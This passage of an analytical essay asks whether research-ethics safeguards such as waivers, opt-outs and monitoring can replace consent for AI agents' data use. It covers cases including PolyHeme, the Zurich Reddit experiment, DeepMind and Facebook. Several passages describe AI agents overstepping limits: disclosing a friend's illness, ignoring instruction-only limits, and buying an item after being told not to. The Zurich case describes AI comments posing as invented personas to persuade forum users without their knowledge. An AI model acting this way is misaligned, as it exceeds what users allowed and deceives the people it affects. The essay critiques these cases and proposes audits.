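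The last reply is that regulators and courts can overrule the company, as they did when Meta relied on legitimate interests for its personalized advertising. But they can examine few companies closely, and a decision may come only after the company has processed the data for years. The objection is therefore strongest against uses that profit the company and that the affected person cannot see, such as the profiles.

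### When the agent chooses its steps

All three replies assume that somebody at the company knows how the agent will use the data. The ICO warns that more capable agents may use information in ways their developers did not anticipate, seek out new information, or reuse data collected for another purpose. Suppose Joan's agent looks up Ruth's address to find a restaurant halfway between the guests. It finds a post by Ruth's daughter about the illness, chooses somewhere quiet, and tells everyone invited why. The deployer's assessment covered only scheduling. Ruth had no chance to object before the agent shared this information, and a regulator could only read the log afterwards.

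A deployer can assess in advance the limits within which the agent chooses its steps, even though it can't assess every step. To arrange a lunch, the agent might be limited to the last month's messages from the people invited, Joan's calendar and a restaurant search. Software would block anything else until a person at the company had assessed the new use. Asking Joan for permission would not be enough, because she can't waive Ruth's objections.

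Such limits would have kept the agent away from the daughter's post, but they would not stop it from inferring an illness from messages it is allowed to read, or from mentioning the illness in an invitation. As in Liu's negotiation tests, software that checks only actions would miss these disclosures. The deployer would need a separate check on what the agent writes, and that check would sometimes miss a hint that Ruth's friends would understand.

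Alternatively, the agent could carry out the balancing test itself before each new use. This might catch some bad ideas, but the company's own software would then be judging the company's case, perhaps thousands of times a day. No data-protection officer could review that many assessments before the agent acted on them.

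## Can safeguards replace consent? Rules and results from research on people

A researcher who studies people and wants to publish has a reason to believe that her study is harmless. She has the same conflict of interest as a deployer that weighs its own interests against Ruth's. American rules therefore require an ethics board, officially called an institutional review board, to approve most studies of people before they begin. In some cases the board may also grant a waiver of consent, which lets a study proceed without the participants' agreement if it meets other conditions.

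Research is a hard test of whether safeguards can replace consent. The doctrine of necessity lets a surgeon operate on an unconscious driver because the operation is for her own good. A trial may assign the same driver at random to one of two treatments, possibly the worse one, mainly to learn which is better for later patients. If safeguards can justify enrolling her without consent, they could plausibly justify letting software read Ruth's messages to arrange a lunch.

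### The five conditions for a waiver

The main American rule, section 46.116(f) in title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), lets an institutional review board waive or alter consent if it finds and documents that a study meets all five of the rule's conditions. The section is part of the Common Rule, a policy for research that federal agencies conduct or support, so it did not bind Facebook when the company altered users' news feeds to study their emotions. In December 2023, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted the same five conditions for studies of drugs and medical devices. FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) explains how the agency interprets them.

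Suppose a researcher wants to use 200,000 old hospital records, without the patients' consent, to find out whether a sleeping pill causes falls. Her study must involve no more than minimal risk. This means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. In 2008, a committee advising the US health department recommended that review boards use the daily life of an average person as the standard. Otherwise, researchers could expose people to more danger because their lives are already more dangerous. Reading the records would not harm the patients, but a leak could, so the board would also check how she stores them.

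She must also show that she could not practicably carry out the study without the waiver. The HHS committee stressed that the research itself has to be impracticable, "and not just impracticable to obtain consent". Some of the 200,000 patients have died or moved, and those who answer a letter may be healthier than the rest, which would distort the result. In other studies, asking for consent would itself do harm, for example if researchers had to relink anonymous records to names to contact people.

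The committee added that convenience, cost and speed alone should not decide the matter. The FDA likewise does not accept a researcher's reluctance to ask for consent as a reason, but it does accept a delay long enough to raise scientific or ethical concerns, such as the several years it would take to collect new samples from patients with a rare disease when a repository already has usable ones.

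Boards seem to apply this condition unevenly. Among 19 randomized trials that obtained consent for some participants and enrolled others under a waiver, the share enrolled without consent ranged from 0.2% to 98.7%. In six of the trials, it was below 10%. A trial that can get consent for 90% of its patients might have been feasible without the rest, although the patients who cannot consent are often the sickest, and leaving them out can bias the result.

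Under the third condition, the researcher may use names or other identifiers only if the study could not practicably be done without them. She might need patients' birth dates to match hospital records with pharmacy records, but not their home addresses.

The waiver must also not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. The FDA disagreed with critics who said that every waiver fails this condition because it takes away a person's right to decide. If the missing consent itself counted as the adverse effect, the condition would allow no waivers. Boards instead check whether a waiver would violate other legal rights and whether participants would be likely to object. A federal law generally requires students' written permission before a university releases their records, so a researcher could not use a waiver to collect 20 years of grades with names attached. For likely objections,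 the HHS committee gives the example of placentas, which have special significance in some cultures.

One comment to the FDA cited a literature review suggesting that many people would refuse to join studies with waived consent if asked. The FDA agreed that boards should consider likely objections, but it declined to make researchers show that most of those people would take part, because it considered this too burdensome. As a result, boards often have to guess what people would say.

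Finally, researchers must give participants additional information afterwards "whenever appropriate". A psychologist who hid the purpose of an experiment would normally explain it at the end. The HHS committee thought this condition usually does not apply to studies of existing records, so the patients who took the sleeping pill may never learn that anyone read their records.

If someone declined to give broad consent to the storage and future research use of her identifiable data or samples, a board may not waive her consent to that use, even for a study that meets all five conditions.

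The FDA defended its rule partly by arguing that boards had been granting such waivers since 1991 and that critics had offered no evidence that the public had lost trust. This is weak support, because people who never learn about a waiver have no reason to lose trust over it.

### The exception for emergency research

Emergency trials can't meet the minimal-risk condition, because the patients may die whichever treatment they get. In 1996, the FDA created what FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) calls a "narrow exception" for them. The current text, in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, allows more risk than the ordinary waiver but requires many more protections:

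- **Medical need.** The patients are in a life-threatening situation, the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and a study is necessary to find out what works.
- **No feasible consent.** The patients' condition prevents them from consenting, the treatment has to start before anyone can consent for them, and researchers could not have identified them beforehand.
- **Prospect of direct benefit.** Animal studies and other evidence suggest that the treatment could help the patients themselves, and its risks are reasonable given their condition and the standard treatment.
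- **Public involvement.** Researchers consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place, publicly disclose its risks and expected benefits before it starts, and disclose the results afterwards.
- **Independent monitoring.** A separate committee oversees the trial's data.
- **Contact and notice.** Researchers try to reach a legal representative while there is still time to ask, or else a relative who may object. They inform the patient or family as soon as feasible, and either can end participation without penalty.

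The trial must also be impracticable without the waiver, and a physician not involved in the trial must agree with the board's findings. If a board refuses to approve the trial, the sponsor must promptly tell the FDA and any other boards reviewing a substantially equivalent trial. This makes it harder for a sponsor to keep submitting a plan until some board accepts it.

### The PolyHeme trial

The best-known dispute under this exception concerned PolyHeme, a blood substitute made from human hemoglobin by Northfield Laboratories. It carries oxygen, keeps longer than blood and does not have to match the patient's blood type, which would make it useful in ambulances. Northfield tested it on 714 badly injured patients at 29 urban trauma centers.

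In the ambulance, patients randomly received either PolyHeme or a salt solution. At the hospital, the salt solution group received blood when they needed it, while the PolyHeme group stayed on PolyHeme for up to 12 hours or six units before they could get blood.

Few people objected to the ambulance stage, since ambulances carried no blood and a salt solution does not carry oxygen. In March 2006, Senator Grassley (2006) asked the FDA to answer an open letter from three bioethicists, Kenneth Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, who objected to the hospital stage. They supported emergency research without consent and accepted that comparing PolyHeme with blood was scientifically worthwhile. But they argued that the consent exception ended once a patient reached a hospital with suitable blood, and that researchers then needed consent to withhold it.

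Northfield's strongest reply was that blood is also an imperfect treatment, since transfusions correlate with organ failure, which PolyHeme might have avoided. Kipnis, King and Nelson answered that badly injured people need more blood and are also more likely to die, so the correlation does not show that transfusions cause the harm. PolyHeme also lacks the clotting factors in blood.

The legal dispute was about the word "unsatisfactory". *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research* (Stonecipher, 2007) explains that FDA guidance from 1998 treated a standard treatment as unproven or unsatisfactory if experts were uncertain whether a new one might be as good or better. The trial arguably met that test. But Stonecipher points out that if any treatment with room for improvement is unsatisfactory, the requirement excludes almost nothing. The rule should be read more narrowly, because uncertainty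 about which treatment is better justifies running a trial but doesn't explain why the trial may proceed without consent.

The 12-hour stage also served people other than the patients. It seemed intended to imitate the situation of wounded soldiers who cannot reach a field hospital, whereas the patients in the trial had a median journey of 26 minutes. The results were not encouraging:

| Outcome | PolyHeme group | Control group |
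|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days | 13.4% | 9.6% |
| Any adverse event | 93% | 88% |
| Serious adverse event | 40% | 35% |
| Multiple organ failure | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| Heart attack, as first reported | 3% | 1% |

The difference in adverse events overall was statistically significant, but the differences in deaths and serious adverse events were not. Later, a committee that did not know which treatment each patient had received found no clear difference in heart attacks. The difference in deaths amounts to one additional death for every 26 patients given PolyHeme, but it could have been due to chance.

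In 2009, the FDA refused to approve PolyHeme, a blood substitute. The trial had missed its main goal, according to Northfield Laboratories' *Northfield Receives Complete Response Letter for PolyHeme(R) BLA* (2009). Chemistry World's *Regulator ruling on artificial blood products causes companies to haemorrhage cash* reports that the FDA also saw a higher risk of significant adverse events, and that Northfield was closing down. DAIC's *Study Says Danger of Blood Substitutes is Under Reported* (2008) describes a pooled analysis of trials of similar blood substitutes that had found 30% more deaths and nearly three times as many heart attacks.

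A bad result doesn't prove that a trial was unethical, and the objection to PolyHeme's hospital stage would have been just as strong if the product had worked. The bigger concern is how the safeguards worked. The FDA and ethics boards in 18 states approved a design whose second stage probably fell outside the exception. Several boards noticed the problem and refused. The rules required the sponsor to pass these refusals on, but Kipnis, King and Nelson could not confirm that anyone had formally reported them to the FDA or that other boards had heard about them.

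### What acceptance afterwards can justify

After an emergency trial, researchers sometimes ask the patients they enrolled without consent, or the patients' relatives, whether they minded. Widespread approval would be reassuring, but these surveys can easily overstate it.

Patients who died cannot take part, and relatives sometimes answer for those who survived. People who recovered also know the outcome, and someone grateful to be alive may approve of everything that happened in the ambulance, including things that made no difference.

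Surveys of the general public avoid some of these problems. *Alternative models of consent in out-of-hospital transfusion trials* (Peddle, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 Canadian adults that accompanied a trial of blood transfusions outside hospitals. Of these adults, 40% found alternatives to prior consent acceptable, 36% said it depended on factors such as the risk and the severity of the injury, and 23% were opposed. In a separate set of 96 interviews, people wanted openness, prompt follow-up from a clinician they trusted, and a guarantee that researchers would use these alternatives only in real emergencies.

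Opt-out rates suggest much less opposition, but they are hard to interpret. People who did not want PolyHeme could wear a bracelet that excluded them from the trial. Lepley, writing for Virginia Commonwealth University, reports that about 50 of the Richmond area's more than one million residents opted out, or fewer than one in 20,000. If even 1% of residents would have refused when asked, the opt-out count missed at least 10,000 people. Most of these people had probably never heard of the trial or did not expect to be badly injured.

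Researchers in the Canadian transfusion trial do more to reach people. Patients receive a study bracelet with a web address at the scene, a letter when they arrive at the hospital and another letter about a month later. They can then withdraw from future data collection, but the researchers keep a minimum set of the data already collected, because losing it could bias the results and hide safety problems. Peddle and colleagues would reconsider the method if unexpectedly many people opted out. They also report that families made no complaints about an earlier study that filmed the treatment of more than 500 trauma patients. Those results are unpublished, however, and filming is much less risky than choosing a treatment.

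Acceptance afterwards gives an ethics board evidence about what future patients would probably want, and it can authorize further blood samples or interviews. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, which followed a trial of plasma in air ambulances, describes how researchers ask patients or their representatives to agree to *continued* participation once the patient is stable. Some researchers call this "deferred consent", although it comes too late to be consent to the treatment already given.

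Later acceptance cannot authorize the original act, just as ratification does not show that an agent had permission when it acted. Even if 90% of patients approve, the other 10% still received a treatment they would have refused, and only the other safeguards can address their complaint.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, disclosed that researchers at the University of Zurich had experimented on its users. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. They wanted to find out how persuasive AI could be in real discussions. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

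Some of the comments described made-up personal experiences. Using different accounts, the AI posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counselor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first read the other user's posting history and inferred their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the argument could appeal to them personally. This model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

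A university ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024 and called this part of it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow all of it. According to the moderators, the committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on people's values, and the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again.

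The researchers replied that users would have behaved differently if they had known about the experiment. They said a person had checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted, and that the public needed to know what malicious users of the same technology could do. The university at first defended the project's value and described the risks as minimal.

The need for secrecy is the most plausible part of this defense, since the American rules also allow a study to withhold information that would bias its results. But keeping a study's purpose secret does not require posing as a rape survivor. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness with downloaded discussions from the same forum, without deceiving the forum's users. That method measures how persuasive readers find an argument, not whether someone in a real discussion changes their mind,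 but it shows that a less intrusive study was possible.

The experiment was not subject to the American waiver conditions, but it would probably have failed at least one. Boards should consider whether the people affected would object, and this community had stated its objection in its rules. Human review of each comment did not help, because the researchers did the reviewing themselves and evidently did not regard invented identities as harmful.

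The university's committee issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers apologized and decided not to publish their results. These consequences may deter others, but they came after people had argued with an invented rape survivor.

### Conditions that could apply to AI agents

The rules suggest five conditions under which a deployer might let an agent act without the affected person's consent. The table applies these conditions to the clearest case, in which Joan's agent reads messages from Ruth and two other friends to find a date for lunch.

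| Condition | In research | For the lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prior approval | An ethics board approves the study, and members with a conflict of interest cannot take part | A board with no stake in the deployer's profits approves this use of friends' messages |
| A bounded class of actions | The researchers follow a written protocol | The agent reads the last month's messages from the guests and proposes dates, and software blocks other uses |
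| Notice | Researchers inform the patient or family as soon as feasible | The agent's first message to Ruth tells her that software reads Joan's mail |
| Opt-out | People can refuse beforehand or withdraw later | A link lets Ruth exclude her messages from the agent, and from other users' agents run by the same company |
| Monitoring | An independent committee oversees the data | Outside auditors check a random sample of logs and can suspend the feature |

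The lunch would also do well under the five waiver conditions. Comparing dates exposes Ruth to little risk, asking her first would itself require using her messages, and the agent cannot arrange a lunch without knowing who is free. Dropping the notice would change this, because Ruth could not opt out of something she had not been told about.

Waiving consent is much harder to justify in Joan's own cases, even though she is the deployer's customer. The deployer can ask her about the electricity bill, so a waiver is unnecessary, however small the bill and however good the safeguards. The emergency exception does not cover the ambulance call either, because it applies only if researchers could not have identified the patients in advance, and the deployer knows who has its fall sensors.

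A spending cap, a log and an easy refund are therefore good reasons for Joan to agree to automatic payments, but they don't remove the need to ask her. Safeguards can most plausibly replace consent for people like Ruth, when the agent makes a small, expected use of information about them and asking first would cause more intrusion than it prevents.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A study's protocol lists what the researchers will do, so the board can see what it is approving. If the researchers add a procedure that involves more than minimal risk, the FDA says the study no longer qualifies for its waiver of consent. An agent's task has no such list, so a board that approved "arranging lunch" might unknowingly approve reading Ruth's daughter's posts too.

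The deployer can narrow the class with software, but Zhang and colleagues' tests showed that an agent does not always follow a limit that exists only in its instructions. A researcher can also depart from a protocol, as the Zurich team apparently did, but she usually knows she is doing it and can be asked why. An agent may exceed its limits thousands of times before anyone looks at the logs.

The purpose also differs. Society accepts some research without consent because the results may help many people, and the emergency rules require researchers to make those results public. Joan's lunch benefits her, her friends and the deployer, but produces no public knowledge. Northfield also hoped to profit from PolyHeme, but its trial had an end date, after which the FDA examined the data and rejected the product. A commercial agent can continue indefinitely, and its deployer usually has no duty to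 publish how often the agent makes mistakes.

The number of people also matters, because a risk that is minimal for each participant can add up, and an ethics board assesses one study at a time. During the FDA's consultation, two comments proposed tracking people who take part in several minimal-risk studies. The FDA declined, partly because a central registry would create new privacy risks. Agents make this problem much larger, since Ruth's messages may pass through a dozen companies' assistants, each making only small use of them, and no single board would see the total.

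The research rules still have some use for agents, but because of these differences, prior approval is weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a trial. Safety therefore has to depend more on monitoring, and approvals should expire unless the deployer can show good results.

### An audit that could test the safeguards

Deployers could test fairly directly whether notice and an opt-out protect people who would have refused. Suppose an independent auditor selects 4,000 people whose messages an agent would read to arrange a meeting. A random half receive a request for permission before the agent reads anything about them, and the other half receive only the notice and an opt-out link. The auditor gets the contact details from the users, with their agreement, so the agent does not have to search anyone's mail for them.

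If 160 people in the first group refuse (8%) and 10 in the second opt out (0.5%), the safeguard has missed about 15 of every 16 people who would have said no. If the two rates are similar, notice with an opt-out works nearly as well as asking. The auditor should count separately the people who never answer, because silence is neither agreement nor refusal, and should later ask a sample of the second group whether they saw the notice. PolyHeme's bracelets could not provide this comparison because nobody put the question directly to a random sample of Richmond's residents.

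The auditor would also have to measure what the agents do. Reviewers who do not know which group a case belongs to could compare complete logs, including the agent's messages to other people, with the approved class of actions. They should not rely on the agent's own summary. Some cases should be planted tests in which the correct step is to stop, such as one where an email mentions an illness and a search tool would reveal more about it.

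Detecting rare harms requires a large sample. If 3,000 reviewed tasks contain no serious harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 people harmed in every million tasks. The deployer should therefore begin with low-risk tasks and agree beforehand on the results that would end the trial. It should also repeat the audit whenever it changes the model or gives the agent a new tool, because the earlier results came from a different system.

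## What goes wrong when another basis is called consent

On a screen, a notice can look much like a request for consent. A deployer can inform Ruth that software reads Joan's mail, or it can write that anyone who emails a user "consents" to the software. The agent does the same thing either way, but the second wording is mislabeled consent because it describes the action as consented to when its real ground, if any, is something else.

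Suppose Joan accepts terms under which she consents to any payment, emergency call, fraud check or report that the deployer considers appropriate. The deployer also believes a state law requires it to report suspected theft from vulnerable adults. If it reports her relative for that reason, its basis is a public mandate, and calling that basis "consent" can do harm even if the report is justified.

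Joan will think she can say no. She might write to the company to withdraw her consent to reports and then speak freely to the agent about her relative, even though the company would report him anyway. If the company had told her about the law, she could have taken legal advice or decided not to connect her bank account.

The company is also likely to skip the safeguards that come with the actual legal basis. A reporting statute normally sets the level of suspicion required and names the office that receives the report, but a clause in the terms of service doesn't have to do either. Someone who acts in an emergency should explain the action to the patient afterwards, but a company that claims its user consented may see no need to explain.

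Calling another basis consent shifts responsibility to the person who clicked "agree". Faden and Beauchamp hold that someone who authorizes an act takes on part of the responsibility for it. If the relative turns out to be innocent, the company can tell him that Joan agreed to the report, even though she had never heard of it.

When another basis is called consent, people might never check whether that basis exists. An employee who wonders why the agent sends reports will find a record of the user's consent and probably stop there. If the state reporting law covers only doctors and bank staff, the company has no mandate, as anyone who looked up the statute would have noticed.

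Mislabeling also makes people take real requests for consent less seriously. After clicking "I agree" thirty times for things that would have happened anyway, Joan has learned that the button makes no difference. When the agent asks whether she wants to send $9,000 to a man she has never met, she may click it without considering the question.

### What people can do under each ground

The label matters because each legal basis gives the affected person different ways to resist an action. The table combines the GDPR's rules on personal data with the legal doctrines that govern other actions.

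| Real ground | What the affected person can do | What she cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Refuse beforehand, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason | Make earlier processing unlawful by withdrawing |
| Contract | End the contract, perhaps at a cost, or sue if the company breaks it | Keep the service but stop a step it cannot work without |
| Fiduciary duty | Dismiss an agent she appointed, demand an account of what he did and recover secret profits | Dismiss a court-appointed guardian without going back to the court |
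| Public mandate | Appeal to a tribunal or court, and object to data processing for a public task | Opt out, or object to processing that a law requires |
| Emergency authority | Refuse in advance if only she is in danger; otherwise learn of the action afterwards, and complain or sue | Expect the rescuer to ask first |
| Legitimate interests | Object for reasons that relate to her own situation, or use any opt-out the company offers | Stop the processing if the company has compelling grounds, except for direct marketing, which she can always stop |

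Consent gives the user the strongest right in the table, because only consent lets her stop the action whenever she likes. A company that claims to rely on consent, but would use another ground if she refused, gives her a weaker right than it claims to.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) bar companies from switching from consent to another lawful basis. A company must choose a basis for each purpose before it starts processing data, tell people which one it chose, and stop if it chose consent and they withdraw it. The EDPB calls it "fundamentally unfair" to tell people that processing rests on consent when the company actually relies on something else. A company that discovers a flaw in its consent form, such as a pre-ticked box, also cannot justify the earlier processing by claiming legitimate interests afterwards.

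Suppose Joan agrees in April that the deployer may use her mail to test new features, then withdraws her consent in May. If the deployer could justify the same testing in June on the basis of legitimate interests, her right to withdraw would be worth very little, because she would have to object, give her reasons and wait while the deployer decided whether its own grounds were compelling.

The company doesn't have to delete everything when she withdraws consent. If it holds her address to send invoices under the contract and marketing with her consent, her withdrawal ends only the marketing. The company may keep using the address for invoices because the two purposes had separate bases from the start.

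It is less clear whether a company may ever change the basis for a single purpose. The EDPB forbids companies to "silently migrate" to another basis after a withdrawal and requires them to notify people of any change, which suggests that an open change is sometimes possible. But it also says a company cannot swap from consent to another basis. The most sensible reading is that a company may start new processing on a different basis if it tells people and meets all the conditions, but may not use the new basis to justify past processing or override a withdrawal. Meta's changes of basis were at least public, so regulators could examine each one.

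### PwC's employees in Greece

The clearest decision on mislabeled consent concerned ordinary personnel records. In 2019, Greece's data-protection authority investigated PwC Business Solutions, part of the accounting group PricewaterhouseCoopers, after a complaint that the company required employees to consent to the processing of their data. PwC had 490 staff in Greece, according to the employment lawyers' network Ius Laboris (2019).

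The Hellenic DPA (2019) held that employees could not freely consent, because of the clear imbalance between them and their employer. The EDPB takes a similar view but allows exceptions. Staff can hardly refuse cameras that watch them work, but they can freely decide whether to appear in the background of a film if those who decline get an equivalent desk elsewhere.

PwC's employees had no such choice. The company needed the data to carry out employment contracts, comply with the law and run its business, so its real grounds were contract, legal obligation and legitimate interests. An employer that must report wages to the tax office can't stop because an accountant withdraws her consent. The regulator found that PwC had given its employees a "false impression" of the basis and had never told them the real one.

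PwC had also asked employees to sign a statement that the data it held were relevant and appropriate to their employment. The regulator considered that this shifted the burden of proving compliance from the company to its staff. PwC did not produce the internal documents the regulator requested to explain the company's choice of legal basis.

The regulator fined PwC €150,000, about 0.36% of its annual turnover of €41.9 million, and gave it three months to correct its processing. The regulator did not order the company to stop keeping personnel records. PwC apparently had good grounds for much of what it did, and it broke the law partly by misdescribing those grounds.

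The regulator went too far in holding that a company may use consent only where no other basis applies. A gym that could rely on legitimate interests to display members' running times may prefer to ask them. That doesn't deceive anyone, as long as the gym removes the times of members who say no.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several public hospitals, relied on consent its patients had never expressed. In July 2015, its clinicians approached DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, about developing software with patient data. This led to Streams, a phone app that helps doctors detect acute kidney injury. According to Powles and Hodson's *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017), the condition is linked to 40,000 deaths a year in the UK.

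The hospital trust signed an agreement with a Google company on September 30, 2015. Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law* recounts that on November 18, DeepMind began processing about 1.6 million partial records that identified patients who had come to the hospitals in the previous five years. When DeepMind announced the project the following February, it did not say how many records it had received or what kind.

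The trust's legal basis was "implied consent for direct care". A patient whose family doctor refers her for a scan does give this kind of consent, because she expects the radiologist to read the referral and shows that she accepts this by going to the appointment. The trust reasoned that Streams was also meant for doctors treating patients.

However, doctors at the hospital were not yet using the app, Streams. Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian (2016), who advised the government on patient confidentiality, pointed out that the trust had done only small-scale tests. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS*, she concluded that the transfer was for testing Streams, "and not for the provision of direct care to patients". According to a correction to Taylor and Wilson's *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Disclosure of Health Data* (2020),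 the trust maintains that it shared the data solely for clinical safety testing.

 

The ICO ruled on July 3, 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. In its announcement, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Royal Free* (2017), the ICO said the trust had not adequately informed patients. According to the National Law Review, the ICO also found that someone who had visited the emergency department in the previous five years would not have expected a third party to use her records to test an app, and that the trust had not shown that the test needed 1.6 million records. The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking to change its practices. DeepMind (2017) responded that the trust had controlled the data throughout and that DeepMind had only followed the trust's instructions.

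Safety testing was a good purpose, since an app that misses kidney injuries could lead to deaths. But calling it direct care made it seem unnecessary for the trust to explain why a smaller set of records would not do, and patients could not use their legal right to object to processing they had not heard of.

The real purpose may also have required a different procedure. English hospitals can seek approval to use confidential records without consent for purposes other than the patients' own care, and an independent Confidentiality Advisory Group reviews the applications. *The Ethical Digital Surgeon* reports that neither the trust nor DeepMind obtained this group's approval.

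The legal position remained disputed. The same article reports that an independent audit later concluded that the trust and DeepMind had not acted unlawfully. In August 2018, the ICO asked Caldicott for her opinion of the audit's approach to confidentiality, noting that her view might be "quite different" (ICO, 2018). Since May 2018, patients have been able to opt out of having their confidential information used for research and planning, a choice that doesn't depend on anyone inferring their consent.

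### Facebook's emotion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to find out whether emotions spread through social networks. It inferred their consent from its Data Use Policy. Adam Kramer of Facebook and the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014.

Software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. For some users, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time they loaded the feed. Other users had negative posts hidden in the same way, and control groups had posts hidden at random. Users who saw fewer positive posts then used roughly one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect.

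Kramer and his colleagues wrote that the experiment was consistent with Facebook's data use policy, to which all users agree when they join, "constituting informed consent for this research". Facebook had not told the users about the experiment or given them a way to decline. Journalists later found that the policy in force during the experiment did not mention research, and that Facebook added the word four months afterward.

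The journal that published the study issued an expression of concern in July 2014. Its editor accepted that the American research rules did not bind Facebook, but worried that the study had not fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Cornell University's ethics board had decided it did not need to review the project, because Facebook had collected the data and the Cornell researchers saw only the results.

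Facebook's defenders could reply that companies test changes to their websites all the time, and that the effect here was tiny. The study might even have qualified for a waiver of consent, since people who knew about it in advance might have written differently. But a board considering a waiver would have asked what a gloomier feed might do to users who were already depressed, and whether Facebook should tell participants afterwards, which would have taken one message. If the researchers had said that asking for consent would have spoiled the results, a board could have checked that claim. By describing the policy as informed consent, they implied that no such review was needed.

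### Implied, presumed and deferred consent

Silence and conduct can sometimes express a real choice. The philosopher A. John Simmons (1976) gives the example of a chairman who announces a new time for the next meeting, asks for objections and hears none. The members have consented because they know what their silence means, have time to object, and could do so easily and without serious harm to themselves. These conditions are useful for judging unspoken consent.

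Implied consent is often real. In *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.* (1891), a ship's surgeon vaccinated a passenger who had joined the line and held up her arm. The Massachusetts court held that he could rely on her behavior, whatever she privately felt. Passengers without proof of vaccination faced quarantine in Boston, so her choice was less free than it looked, but she knew what the surgeon was about to do. By contrast, the patients whose records went to DeepMind did not know there was anything to accept or refuse.

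A surgeon who operates on an unconscious driver acts on emergency authority. People sometimes say that the driver gave implied or presumed consent, but this is a fiction, because he communicated nothing. Calling it consent does usefully remind the surgeon that the driver's wishes matter, but emergency authority already requires her to respect a known refusal.

Organ donation lies in between. Wales in 2015 and England in 2020 introduced "deemed consent", under which most adults count as willing to donate after death unless they have recorded a refusal or their families can show that they objected. The laws exclude children, people who lacked the capacity to understand the system for a significant period before death, and people who had lived in the country for less than a year. Silence comes close to meeting Simmons's conditions when someone knows about the law and could opt out online in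 a few minutes. If they have never heard of it, the donation rests on a public mandate instead. Legislators may have good reason to rely on that mandate, since patients die waiting for transplants. "Deemed" is also a more accurate word than "presumed", because it describes how the law treats people rather than what they thought.

*Deferred* consent in emergency trials is consent only to what is still to come, such as more blood tests, because the earlier treatment was given without it. Researchers could avoid the confusion by asking for "consent to continue" instead.

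### People who feel bound by fine print

Calling another basis consent would do less damage if people ignored the label. Hardly anyone reads online terms before accepting them, so legal scholars have often treated fine print as harmless. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) tested what happens when people read the terms after something has gone wrong.

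In their first study, participants read about William, who signs up for a car payment plan after a salesman tells him that it has no fees. He then discovers a $2.99 fee on every payment, which the contract he didn't read discloses. The 57 participants without legal training were more likely than 57 students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools to think that he was stuck with it:

| Participants who agreed that | No legal training | Legal training |
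|---|---|---|
| A court would probably make William pay | 84% | 51% |
| William consented to the fees | 62% | 38% |
| It is fair to make William pay | 32% | 21% |

Many people evidently thought that William had consented to something he had been deceived about, even though most of them considered the result unfair.

The second study asked 100 people what they would do in a similar situation. When the contract disclosed the fee, 73% said they would simply pay and 10% said they would take legal action, compared with 15% and 57% when the contract did not mention it. The seller told the same lie in both versions. A term that nobody read before signing made people much less willing to challenge the fee.

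A third study with 151 participants separated the effect of the lie from that of the contract. In one scenario, a customer buys an "unlimited" calling plan and later has to pay extra for exceeding 1,000 minutes a month. Participants rated how far the customer was bound to pay on a seven-point scale. When the terms disclosed the limit, the seller's lie made practically no difference. The average rating was 4.83 without the lie and 4.90 with it. The average fell to 2.14 when the seller had lied and the terms did not mention the limit.

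Furth-Matzkin and Sommers recruited 300 people and told some of them that William's state might let a deceived customer out of his contract. This raised the share who would take legal action from 15% to 52%, and cut the share who would give in from 65% to 26%. Even then, participants thought William had consented more fully when the contract mentioned the fee than when it did not.

The losses were imagined, and the participants came from online panels. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers suspect that people overstate how readily they would complain. If so, real customers would complain even less. The result also fits earlier research by Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), who found that people thought it fair to hold signers to unread terms, even in a contract they considered unreasonably long.

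None of these experiments tested mislabeled consent directly, but they suggest how it could protect a company. If Joan finds the clause about reports and concludes she agreed to it, she may never ask whether a law required the report. Regulators depend partly on complaints, and the PwC investigation began with one.

### What an agent's records can prove

AI agents create far more records than a paper contract does, and a deployer may mistake these for proof of consent. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from her account, the agent provider's show her instruction, and the payment service's show the charge. All three are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task she set.

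The cause may be a standing permission. The user connects the agent to her account once, and the agent receives an access token, a piece of data that the shop's system accepts as proof of authority. Weeks later, the token still works at the checkout even though she has just said not to buy, because the shop receives the token but not her instruction.

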